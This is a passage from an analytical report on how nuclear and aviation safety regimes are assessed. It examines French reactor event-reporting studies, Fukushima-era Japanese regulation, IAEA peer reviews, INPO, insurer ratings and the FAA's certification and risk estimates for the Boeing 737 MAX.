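| Output lost to unexpected stops | 3.3% | −0.03 percentage points | No |

Bizet and colleagues conclude that better-funded commissions made managers comply more fully with the reporting rules but had no detectable effect on safety. They accept that managers may instead have become better at noticing events, since the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In one place they say reports increased by 1% for every €1,000 of extra funding, and in another for every €2,000. The €1,000 figure matches the estimate in the table, while the €2,000 figure is close to the estimates that don't allow for each reactor's lasting characteristics.

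The evidence for the increase is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to +0.28 reports per €1,000, so it includes zero. The interval may also be too narrow, because reactors at the same site share a commission and a budget, the data come from only 14 commissions, and the standard errors do not appear to account for either fact. The windfalls predict the budgets only just strongly enough to meet the customary standard. The result disappeared when the study used the logarithm of the budget instead of the budget.

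The result for safeguard systems is also hard to believe. The estimate is 0.028 fewer events for each extra €1,000, so an extra €7,500 would eliminate them. The sample contains only about 49 such events, so chance or a flaw in the instrument is a more likely explanation than a commission having so large an effect. But if the estimate is right, extra monitoring did improve safety, which contradicts the study's main conclusion. Bizet and colleagues interpret the decrease as a sign that managers saw slightly more downside to reporting, and give more weight to the lack of change in lost output.

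The result for automatic shutdowns also does not rule out an effect of monitoring on safety, because the sample has only about 190 shutdowns. If the estimate is as noisy as the one for all reports, relative to how much each count varies, its margin of error is about 3.6% of the average shutdown rate for each €1,000. The study could therefore have missed a percentage fall in shutdowns several times larger than the estimated 1% increase in reports.

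Bizet and colleagues also predicted what would have happened in 2014 if every commission had received the same budget, with total spending unchanged. Reports would have risen from 11.9 to 13.6 per reactor, or by 82 across 48 reactors. Most of this increase seems to come from the exponential form of their model, in which each extra €1,000 multiplies a reactor's expected reports by about 1.01. Suppose two reactors each report 11.9 events, but the first one's commission has a budget €48,000 (one standard deviation in the sample) above the average and the second one's has a budget €48,000 below it. Giving both commissions the average budget multiplies the first reactor's reports by 0.60 and the second's by 1.66, which raises the average number of reports to 13.4. The model would predict the same increase if extra money reduced reporting by the same factor, because the two multipliers would swap.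 The prediction is therefore little help in deciding how to fund the commissions.

### A result that changed sign

An early conference abstract on the project gave the opposite result. Each extra €30,000 for the commissions was associated with about one fewer report per reactor per year, which the abstract interpreted as a sign that operators were taking more care. It too used unexpected changes in departmental budgets as the instrument. Without the instrument, the 2017 paper also finds a decrease, of about 0.7 reports for every €30,000, but it is not statistically significant. With the new instrument, the paper finds an increase of about four.

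*Comment on “Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring”* (Chabé-Ferret, 2017), an economist's discussion of the work at a June 2017 conference, describes a version that used a third instrument, the number of Green party candidates, in place of forecasting errors. That version also found a small increase in reporting and no effect on safety. Chabé-Ferret thought this fitted recent experiments on inspections, but worried that commissions had the most money where the plants were large and old, which would produce more reports anyway. Controlling for each reactor's lasting characteristics largely deals with differences in size, but with that control the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

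The estimates based on Green candidates and on forecasting errors agree, which is mildly reassuring. But the choice of instrument can change the result from fewer reports to more, so the usual margin of error understates the uncertainty. It accounts for sampling error but not for the researchers' choice of method.

Later work reached the same conclusion. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2020; published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2022) used records going back to 1978, which also covered breaches of radiation and environmental standards. It found that monitoring significantly increased compliance and had "little or no direct effect on safety". It is plausible that monitoring makes managers more candid, since commissions receive the event reports and can embarrass a manager who hides something. The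 safety result is better understood as a failure to find an effect than as evidence that there is none.

### Do older reactors shut down more often?

The studies of reactor age use the same French reports. Their results matter because the regulator agreed to let the 32 oldest reactors operate for up to 50 years instead of the 40 originally intended, according to Associated Press' *France extends lifetime of its oldest nuclear reactors*.

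In the February 2017 version, Bizet and colleagues analysed 1,100 reactor-years from 1997 to 2015. They found that each extra year of age in the 900-megawatt series was associated with 15% more automatic shutdowns in 1997, but only 6% more in 2014. They concluded that ageing made reactors slightly less safe and that EDF had become much better at managing it. When they used all reported events instead of shutdowns, the effect of age disappeared. They inferred that differences in reporting had hidden the effect.

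The fall from 15% to 6% may come more from the model than from any change at EDF. The model allowed the effect of age to vary from year to year but had no separate term for the year itself. It therefore gave a brand-new reactor the same expected shutdown rate in 1997 as in 2014. Suppose this starting rate is 0.2 a year, and reactors average 1.4 shutdowns a year throughout the period. If their average age is 16 in 1997, the modelled rate has to grow by about 13% per year of age to get from 0.2 to 1.4. By 2014 their average age is 33, and growth of 6% is enough. The estimated effect of ageing roughly halves even though the shutdown rate has not changed.

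The October revision added year effects, which made another problem harder to avoid. If shutdowns fall as a reactor gets older, the cause could be experience at that reactor, better practice across the country, or something about reactors built at that time. Because a reactor's age is the current year minus its start-up year, data cannot separate these three explanations without an extra assumption. Bizet and colleagues assumed that reactors at the same site are alike except for age, after allowing for any special features of the first one built. This let them compare neighbouring reactors that started up in different years.

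The result was very different, with automatic shutdowns falling by an average of 42% with each decade of operation, though the effect varied between sites. A more detailed version of the model produced a "bathtub" curve, in which events become less frequent as staff gain experience and more frequent again as equipment wears out. In *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2022) also find that safety improves at first and eventually declines, based on more than 13,000 incidents.

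The bathtub pattern is more credible than the first result, but it can't tell a regulator when to close a reactor. In simplified form, the model is

logarithm of the event rate = constant − a × age + b × age²

and events are least frequent at age a/(2b). The data can reveal the curvature, b, without the assumption about neighbouring reactors, but a depends on it. With b at 0.002 and a at 0.10 (both invented), safety is best at 25 years. If a is 0.16, the best age is 40. The gaps between neighbouring reactors are often only a few years, so a small error in the comparison could move the turning point by a decade or more.

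In the October version, total reports rose by about 20% with each decade of reactor age, while shutdowns fell. Greater candour could explain this, but so could a real difference between the two kinds of event. According to Bizet and colleagues, most reported events happen during maintenance, when the reactor isn't running and can't shut down automatically. An old reactor that needs more repairs could therefore have both more maintenance errors and fewer shutdowns. EDF also loses revenue whenever a running reactor stops, so it has a particular reason to prevent shutdowns. Comparing the two counts isolates the effect of candour only if age otherwise affects both in the same way.

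### The cracks of 2021 and 2022

In late 2021, ultrasonic tests during a ten-year inspection at Civaux, one of the two sites with 1,450-megawatt reactors, found cracks in pipes connected to the emergency cooling system. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension cracks in a chemical environment it would otherwise withstand. EDF shut the other three reactors in the series to check them and later found similar damage in the 1,300-megawatt series. Together with ordinary maintenance, the checks and repairs left 32 of the country's 56 reactors out of service at one point in summer 2022.

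The number of automatic shutdowns did not indicate a problem. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* reports 15 across the fleet that year and says the annual average had fallen by a factor of four over two decades. The outages partly explain the low figure. But even if reactors ran for only half the year, 15 shutdowns would be about 0.5 per reactor-year of operation, less than half the average of 1.1 between 1997 and 2015.

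A reactor can keep running with a cracked pipe that still holds water. The danger appears only if the pipe breaks, either on its own or under load when an accident requires the emergency system. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for a similar reason, and in both cases workers found the damage by examining the metal.

The studies of French reports were even less likely to reveal a generic defect, because Bizet and colleagues removed generic events from their data. They did so because the regulator advised them that these events reflect EDF's efforts to learn more about its designs. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how local managers behave, but it leaves out the main hazard of a standardised fleet. Keeping the events would not have helped much, because the year effect would absorb a defect that affected every reactor in the same year.

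Event counts only partly pointed to the vulnerable designs. The 1,450-megawatt reactors, where the cracks first appeared, had significantly more reported events than the 900-megawatt series, but the regulator attributed this to their complex design, which had caused many events in their early years. Within the 1,300-megawatt series, the later of the two designs was more prone to the cracks but had fewer reported events than the earlier one. The oldest reactors, which anyone looking for ageing would have examined first, were much less affected.

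Shutdowns are also becoming too rare for many comparisons. France's 56 reactors had 15 in 2022. At that rate, detecting a doubling across the fleet would take about 20 months of data, compared with under five months at the 1997–2015 average. Comparing two sites with four reactors each would take about 23 years.

Even a precise count would give a harmless shutdown the same weight as a dangerous one. The American precursor programme instead scores each event by how close it came to core damage. France could do something similar, because EDF and the regulator already estimate how much each reported event adds to the chance of a meltdown, as Bizet and colleagues mention in a footnote. Adding up these estimates by site or series would measure danger better than counting reports, though it would still miss a crack that nobody had found.

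## Peer review and institutional comparison before and after Fukushima

In both France and the United States, counts of shutdowns and reports missed damage that nobody had found. Evaluators can also judge a safety regime by its design: how independent and expert the regulator is, how it writes its rules, and whether it can enforce them. Scholars compare regimes across countries, regulators invite foreign colleagues to review their work, and American operators review one another's plants. All three kinds of assessment existed before the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, so the accident can be used to test whether they give any warning.

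### American rules and French dialogue

Lévêque (2013), in *La sûreté nucléaire*, judges regulators by their independence, competence, transparency and strength. A regulator needs independence from both the industry and a government that may want cheap electricity or reactor exports. Lévêque considers the American and French regulators good models on all four counts, though they work in very different ways.

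American regulators wrote detailed requirements, issuing about one new regulation or guide in 1967 and 25 in 1977. Such rules can take decades to enforce. In 1980, after the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC told operators to keep main and backup cables six metres apart, or to install automatic extinguishers or barriers that could hold back a fire for three hours. Operators thought this excessive, one sued, and nearly 50 reactors still did not comply in 2010.

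The NRC has since moved towards rules that set a required result and leave the method to the operator. Under a 2002 guide, it can accept a change that makes a plant slightly less safe. For example, an operator may raise a plant's core damage frequency by up to 1 in a million per reactor-year if the plant's total is below 1 in 100,000.

French regulators issued fewer than 35 guides and rules between 1980 and 2013, most of them a few pages long, and settled many other matters in technical discussions with EDF. They also avoided defining how safe a reactor had to be. In 1977 the industry minister wrote to EDF that a reactor's chance of causing "unacceptable consequences" should not exceed 1 in a million a year. His officials had reached this figure with a rough calculation. France planned to run 50 reactors for 40 years, or 2,000 reactor-years, and the officials wanted the expected number of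 accidents in that time to be between 0.01 and 0.001. EDF objected that a probabilistic target was premature, and in 1978 the minister replied that the figure was only an order of magnitude.

Mangeon and Pallez (2018), in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*, used about 300 archive documents from 1960 to 1985 to explain why the French relied on guides without clear legal force. They found a small circle of engineers from EDF, the atomic energy commission and the industry ministry, who had attended the same schools and preferred to settle disagreements among themselves. The ministry also wanted to build reactors quickly and thought American licensing caused delays. Opponents of nuclear power were challenging building permits in court, and Mangeon and Pallez think officials probably kept technical rules non-binding partly to avoid public hearings and more disputes.

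They infer that last motive from the circumstances, but the closeness of the experts is well documented. Mangeon worked at IRSN, the body that then advised the French regulator, so he knew the institutions well, but as an insider. Foreign customers pushed France the other way. South Africa's power company criticised the French bid for two reactors because the national rules behind it were weak. EDF and the manufacturer Framatome then began to codify their design and construction practices.

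Lévêque's comparison is more useful for identifying trade-offs than for ranking the two regimes, because he doesn't measure how much safety either country gained or lost by its choices. NRC inspectors who work at a plant every day learn a great deal about it, but they live among its staff and may grow too close to them. The French regulator posted no resident inspectors for fear of this. The risk of capture, in which a regulator serves the industry's interests, is also higher in a country with one operator, because the regulator has fewer sources of information. Lévêque has a good opinion of the American regulator's independence, but *“Worst Cases” Reimagined in a Post-COVID Context* (2025) argues that after Fukushima the American industry effectively took control by presenting stronger technical measures as the answer to safety concerns.

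### Japan's regulator before 2011

Lévêque uses Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) as an example of how not to regulate. NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and had no budget or staff of its own. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to supervise NISA but could not investigate or penalise it, and a third organisation carried out some of the inspections. Japan's parliament, the Diet, had created the commission in 1978 after a radiation incident aboard a nuclear-powered ship, according to an annex to the IAEA's 2015 report on Fukushima. Japan had therefore already tried to separate safety advice from the promotion of nuclear power.

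Nearly 70 senior ministry officials had moved into top jobs at the electricity companies, and 13 sat on their boards in 2011. The ministry could also be hostile to people who reported problems. In 2000 an engineer from General Electric told it that TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, had falsified safety records. The ministry gave his name to TEPCO and took no other action for two years.

Seven of Japan's ten electricity companies eventually admitted to deceiving the regulator. TEPCO acknowledged 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, and in 2007 it admitted failing to report six emergency shutdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. Even shutdowns can therefore go undetected, at least where the operator also runs the regional grid, as TEPCO did.

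Japan's rules were also weaker, requiring plants to withstand a power cut of 30 minutes, while the United States and most other countries required eight hours. Japanese working groups considered a stricter rule and decided it was unnecessary. An eight-hour rule would not have been enough to save Fukushima Daiichi, however, because the plant was without power for days.

The Diet set up its own commission, which reported in 2012. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly man-made disaster" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2012, an American opinion site). The commission described relations between regulators and companies as incestuous. Haruki Madarame, the head of the Nuclear Safety Commission, told the inquiry that operators proposed the cheapest standards, the authorities approved them, and the operators then cited the approval as a reason to do nothing more.

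### Criteria chosen after the accident

The comparison rests on the inference that regimes with independent, competent, transparent and strong regulators have fewer accidents. Fukushima seems to support this, but Lévêque and the inquiries assessed Japan knowing that the accident had happened there. Tillement and Borraz, in *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima*, argue that people in the nuclear world stressed Japan's lack of an independent regulator and its deference to authority to suggest that such an accident could not happen elsewhere. Before the accident, many had considered Japan a leading modern country. Kurokawa put part of the blame on Japanese culture, whereas Common Dreams described Japan's regulatory failings as normal worldwide.

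Independence, however, was already a criterion before the accident. In a 2007 Cambridge working paper, Bredimas and Nuttall compared reactor licensing in seven countries, including Japan, and made regulatory independence one of their four main factors. Lévêque also repeats a French journalist's story about the head of a foreign safety authority, who had said that the next nuclear accident would be in Japan because its regulator was too dependent on politics and industry. The prediction was good, but the person who made it is unnamed, and if other regulators had wrongly named other countries, nobody would now repeat their predictions.

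Mangeon and Pallez's account suggests that France once had many of the same weaknesses as Japan, but no disaster:

| | France in the late 1970s | Japan before 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's place in government | Industry ministry, which also oversaw EDF | Economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power |
| How rules came about | Regulator, its experts and EDF drafted them together | Operators proposed standards and authorities approved them |
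| Openness | Letters setting out the main safety options stayed unpublished | Most decisions and inspection reports stayed unpublished |
| Personal ties | Same schools, and engineers moved between organisations | Officials retired to jobs with operators |
| Worst accident | Small partial meltdown at Saint-Laurent in 1980 | Three core meltdowns at Fukushima |

France did not make its regulator independent of the ministries until 2006. For three decades, the country failed at least two of Lévêque's four tests but had no disaster. Its regulators' competence may have made up for this, since Lévêque rates the quality of their technical debates highly. But France may also have been lucky. If two countries have had only one severe accident between them, one of them will have a clean record however well it regulates.

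The Onagawa plant suggests that the operator mattered as well as the regulator. It was nearer the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and met a wave of the same height, but its reactors shut down safely. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company that ran it, had insisted on protection against a tsunami 14.8 metres high, although no rule required it. His former colleagues told this story after the accident, so hindsight may have shaped it too. But both plants had the same regulator, so bad regulation alone did not cause the meltdowns. A stronger regulator would have required such protection at every plant instead of depending on individuals like Hirai.

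### The 2007 review mission

The IAEA reviews national regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service, but only when a government asks. The agency sends a team, mostly of experts from other countries' regulators, to compare the host's laws, staffing, inspections and enforcement with the IAEA's safety standards. The team presents its main conclusions at the end of the visit and delivers a full report some months later. A follow-up team may check progress after a few years, but the agency cannot force a country to take its advice.

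About a dozen experts visited NISA from 25 to 30 June 2007, and the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) was published in December. According to Lévêque, its readers would have thought that Japanese regulation worked fairly well. The team praised several practices and noted much progress. It also observed that Japan had all the functions of a regulator but scattered them among several bodies, and that NISA did not systematically inspect how operators dealt with safety incidents. Lévêque thinks Japanese rules of courtesy made the reviewers tone down their criticism, so that only readers of the reports on other countries would have noticed it.

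After the mission, NISA began talks with the electricity companies about rules for severe accidents. The companies wanted to avoid upgrades that would interrupt production, requirements that would force reactors to close, and anything that could hurt them in court. NISA's director-general told them he shared their worries about lawsuits and lost output and would like to settle the matter privately before convening any formal committee. The talks had produced nothing by March 2011 and became public only because of the inquiry into the accident.

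NISA did even less about inspections. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said in 2016 that the 2007 mission had raised the problem and Japan never acted on it (Claims Journal, *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety*, 2016). The Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ) pointed out that the 2007 review had been limited in scope and that the government had not asked for the follow-up. It contrasted this with Sweden, where an incident at the Barsebäck plant had exposed an inadequate safety review. In response, the head of the Swedish regulator commissioned outsiders to examine his agency's competence and followed their advice.

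Japan therefore ignored some good advice, but the review also failed. The reviewers saw that inspections were weak and responsibilities scattered, as later inquiries and missions confirmed, but they did not convey that these faults were dangerous. They could hardly have uncovered private dealings between NISA and the companies in six days, but TEPCO's falsification of records had been public knowledge since 2002 and alone justified a much blunter report. Foreign regulators may also hesitate to embarrass a colleague who could one day review them.

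Researchers could test whether the mission reports contained a warning that readers missed by removing the countries' names from every report published before March 2011 and asking experts to rank the regulators from best to worst. If Japan came near the bottom, the method worked but the reports were worded too politely, whereas a middle ranking would mean the reviewers had missed what mattered. Experts might recognise Japan from the details, so summaries of the findings would work better than whole reports.

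### Later missions

In January 2012 an eight-person IAEA team reviewed how NISA was checking whether Japanese plants could withstand extreme events. The IAEA praised NISA for "a notable level of transparency", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Diet's commission published its damning report less than six months later, and Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that September. The two verdicts are compatible because the IAEA team reviewed only one programme, which NISA ran under intense scrutiny. But a government could easily use praise for one programme to defend the whole regulator. The team also said that NISA should eventually require operators to have comprehensive accident management programmes, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Japan's stress tests*. NISA and the companies had dropped a similar reform before the accident.

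A full mission reviewed the NRA in January 2016. It lasted 12 days, twice as long as the 2007 mission. The IAEA (2016) announced that the new regulator had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led the team, said more bluntly that the inspection rules were very complex and rigid, and that inspectors should be able to go where they wanted at any time.

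This time Japan acted. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the NRA planned to change the law, have the new rules in force by 2020, and send five inspectors to train with the American NRC. The 2020 target was 13 years after the first mission had raised the problem. Japan also accepted a follow-up visit, which took place in January 2020.

Reviewers gave similar advice on inspections in 2007 and 2016, so the different response was probably due more to the accident and the new regulator than to the quality of the review. Andrews‐Speed and Putra (2024), who studied France, Japan and India, argue that creating an independent regulator requires radical reform, and that opportunities for such reform are rare. *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority* describes the NRA's independence as unexpected, because nuclear regulators tend to be less independent and less powerful than those in other sectors.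 Review missions may therefore be most useful when a government already wants to change and needs to know how.

An earlier mission to the United States found that American plants had often done less than those in many other countries to replace old equipment with better technology. Lévêque links this to the cost of changing American rules. Since a court decision in 1987, the NRC has had to show by cost-benefit analysis that any requirement beyond "adequate protection" of the public would bring a substantial gain in safety. The mission's finding is more informative than a list of good practices because it compares countries, but it doesn't show that American reactors are more likely to melt down. New equipment may add little to the safety of a well-maintained plant.

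### INPO and the worst performer

American operators began to review one another after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO had about 400 employees by 2013. Every two years, a team of its staff and experts from other companies evaluates each plant. The chief executives of all the operators then meet to discuss the results. Those with the worst plants face their peers' disapproval and have to correct the faults, and INPO can expel a company that does not improve.

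Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why competitors would agree to this. After Three Mile Island, operators realised that an accident at the worst plant could ruin them all, because the public and the regulator would not distinguish between good and bad companies.

A shared danger does not by itself make companies cooperate. Suppose one of 25 companies can buy a safety upgrade for $10 million (the figures are invented). The upgrade would save that company an expected $4 million in accident losses and each of the other 24 an expected $500,000. It would be worth $16 million to the industry, but the company would lose $6 million by paying for it alone. Economists would therefore expect companies to leave safety to others once the memory of the accident had faded.

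Lévêque argues that INPO lasted because its members had more at stake than embarrassment. American operators share the cost of compensating the public after an accident at any of their plants. Their mutual insurance company requires INPO membership and charges less to companies with better ratings. INPO also gives its reports and ratings to the NRC, which can fine a company or shut down a reactor. On this account, peer pressure works because a regulator backs it. INPO also helps good practices spread between companies. This benefit grows with the number of operators, so it may be smaller in the similar body proposed for the few frontier AI developers.

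Lévêque considers INPO a success that steadily improved American plants and narrowed the gap between the worst and the average. David and colleagues found improvement at the riskiest plants, which fits this view. But every operator joined INPO, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the NRC's stricter rules.

The Millstone plant in Connecticut is evidence that peer pressure can fail. In the mid-1980s its owner, Northeast Utilities, adopted a strategy of low costs and low safety, according to a study by Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal at Yale that Lévêque describes. Safety deteriorated for about a decade until the NRC made the company shut all three reactors in 1996. The share price fell by 80%, but the managers had already collected millions of dollars in bonuses. INPO was evaluating American plants throughout this period and did not prevent the decline. The theory that companies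 are hostages of each other assumes that managers want what is good for the company in the long run, but Millstone's managers had reasons not to.

INPO keeps its ratings from the public. The main argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. American companies and regulators often meet in court, where opponents can use a company's words and documents against it, so staff will probably admit more to fellow engineers if the conversation stays private. Secrecy also makes it easier for chief executives to criticise each other's plants frankly.

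Because INPO keeps its ratings confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether they predict safety problems. A researcher would need to know how INPO rated Davis-Besse and Millstone before their problems came to light, and how it rated plants that stayed out of trouble. INPO could let independent researchers compare old ratings with later accident precursors and publish only the overall result. Ten-year-old ratings are unlikely to embarrass many of the people now running the plants. Without such a study, the case for the ratings rests mainly on the word of people who have seen them.

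After Chernobyl, operators worldwide founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Lévêque called it a pale copy of INPO. When he wrote in 2013, WANO's reviews were neither systematic nor compulsory, it gave the results only to the operator concerned, and it did not rate or rank plants. WANO was therefore as secretive as INPO, but its members did not face the pressure from other chief executives, insurers and a regulator that made INPO's secrecy tolerable. It was also the only body of its kind that could reach badly run plants in other countries, since a national regulator has no power abroad.

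### What insurers charge

Insurers have to judge a plant for themselves, and they lose money if they are wrong. In the 1980s, American Nuclear Insurers provided each plant with $160 million of cover for damage to the public. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes how the insurer adjusted premiums by an "Engineering Rating Factor", based on radiation exposure, regulatory performance, significant events and the condition of the containment. The rating could cut a plant's premium by 20% or raise it by 30%.

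The average premium was about $800,000 a year, so the best and worst ratings differed by about $400,000 in premium. At the electricity price Dubin and Rothwell assumed, an 850-megawatt reactor produced $400,000 worth of electricity in less than seven hours. Managers may have learned something about their plant from the rating, but the difference in premium can't have changed their behaviour much.

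Larger sums might have done so. If an accident cost more than $160 million, every operator had to contribute up to $5 million per reactor, however safe its own plants were. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how quickly an operator would install a new safety system if this contribution rose to $65 million. With equal contributions, the operator would wait 3.58 years. If installing the system cut its contribution by 30%, it would wait only 1.65 years. The model assumes a company that calculates its interests precisely, and no one tested these figures on real operators.

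Premiums are also a poor guide to the absolute risk. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that if 60% of the premium went to administration, the rest implied a 0.9% chance per reactor-year of an accident that seriously harmed the public, at least 30 times the NRC's estimate. At that rate, 100 reactors would have had nearly one such accident a year, which was not happening. The insurers were probably charging extra because they had little experience to go on, and they refunded part of the premiums after ten years.

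Insurers' ratings are not a fully independent check on the regulator or INPO either. American Nuclear Insurers based its ratings partly on each plant's record with the NRC, and the operators' mutual insurer used INPO's ratings. If inspectors and peer reviewers both overlooked a corroding reactor lid, the plant's owner would probably still pay a safe plant's premium.

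## FAA certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gets most of its evidence that a new airliner is safe from the manufacturer. Under delegated certification, some of the manufacturer's employees also decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complies with the rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and several inquiries then examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft.

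### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new design, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's finding that the design meets the safety rules. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure by how severe its effect would be, and the rules require more severe failures to be less likely.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate |
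|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

The limit for each potentially catastrophic failure, one in a billion flight hours, came from a rough calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators arbitrarily assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. The rules also forbid any single fault from being catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

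Manufacturers show compliance mainly with fault trees. As in a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment, the calculated failure rate can be far too low if analysts underestimate common-cause failures.

The FAA lets a unit of Boeing employees approve much of this work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, describes delegation as common worldwide because it gives regulators access to industry expertise. Foreign authorities then accept most of the home regulator's findings and examine selected topics themselves.

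### Downer's objection, and a reply

No test programme could confirm a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to claim that rate with 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours. Boeing (2026) reports nearly 1,000 test flights for the 737-10, the largest MAX. If those flights averaged three hours each, an accident-free programme would rule out only rates above about one accident in 1,000 hours.

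John Downer's *Rational Accidents* argues that calculation cannot fill this gap, because it depends on engineers' judgements about which failures matter and whether the backups are independent. In his view, jetliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly and airlines fly them for many millions of hours. *The Recursive Cycle for Ultra Reliability*, Li's review of the book, describes a cycle in which engineers collect faults from service, study them and refine the design. Downer argues that reactors lack long service and stable designs, so the success of jetliners is no reason to trust a reactor's calculated safety.

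The world's nuclear reactors have run for 20,200 reactor-years, or about 177 million hours. The FAA's testimony to Congress, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), reports more than 90 million American airline flights in ten years. Assuming two hours a flight, one country's airlines flew about as many hours in a decade as the world's reactors have run in their entire history.

The best reply is that 20,200 reactor-years are enough to check the usual target of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the world should have had about two melts, and it has had three. Component failures and precursors also provide service experience without a melt. The French fleet has the stable designs that Downer values, and its engineers found cracked pipes in 2021 through inspections, as airlines find cracks in wings.

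This reply works for the world's reactors as a group, but not for a new design or for an operator that claims one meltdown in a million reactor-years. Precursor scores also depend on the kind of model that Downer distrusts.

### A new function on a 1967 design

By Downer's criteria, the MAX should have been a safe aircraft, because it was the fourth generation of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967 and the previous generation had a good record. But Boeing gave it larger engines, which changed its handling when the nose was high. To compensate, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

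MCAS relied on one sensor measuring the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes a false reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

According to *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the aviation blog Satcom Guru, Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as major, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Pilots had to do so almost every time, because a major failure is allowed to occur once in 100,000 flight hours. If just 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, the malfunction would cause a crash once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the limit for a catastrophic failure.

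Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

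A defender of Downer could reply that MCAS was new, so it had none of the service experience that made the older 737 trustworthy. This is fair, but it makes the theory less useful to regulators. If people can tell only after a crash whether a change was small, the FAA can't use the advice to "change designs slowly" to decide which changes to examine.

The crashes were strong evidence of a bad design. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives about two fatal crashes per million flights for the MAX, based on unofficial estimates, and one per 10 million for its predecessor. At the predecessor's rate, the chance of two or more crashes in a million flights would be about 1 in 200. Airliners fly so often that accident counts can reveal a very dangerous aircraft type within two years, but they could not do so for a reactor.

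The FAA's usual safety measure did not reveal the danger of the 737 MAX. In May 2019, the agency testified that American airlines had had one passenger death in ten years. That record did not include either MAX crash because both happened abroad, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

The FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate the danger from a fault in aircraft already in service. Analysts multiply the chance of the fault, the chance that it leads to an accident, and the number of flights or hours in which the fault could occur.

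On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for recovering from the fault. Its analysts completed their risk estimate on 3 December. They predicted 15.4 fatal crashes over the fleet's life unless Boeing changed the software, a widely reported figure that already assumes 99 in 100 crews would recover with the new instructions. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* adds that the analysts predicted 2,921 deaths.

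The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives the expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft a lifetime of 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would be about one per 28 million hours. That rate is roughly 36 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, even with the optimistic assumption about pilots.

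The committee's staff wrote that the FAA was predicting a fatal crash every two years. That average is right for the full fleet, but airlines had only 387 MAX aircraft in March 2019. For a fleet of that size, the FAA's estimate implied a fatal crash about every 24 years.

The FAA let the aircraft fly because it expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019, so the risk it accepted was that of a crash before then. The table estimates that risk by scaling the FAA's figure to the number of aircraft in service from December to the end of July, assuming Boeing kept delivering them at the same pace.

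| Share of crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.5 |

Waiting carried about a 3% chance of another crash if the FAA's figure was right, but a more than even chance if the true figure was 1 in 2. Nobody had measured this figure, although the decision depended almost entirely on it.

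Analysts often have to guess this number. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that for a different analysis he asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable.

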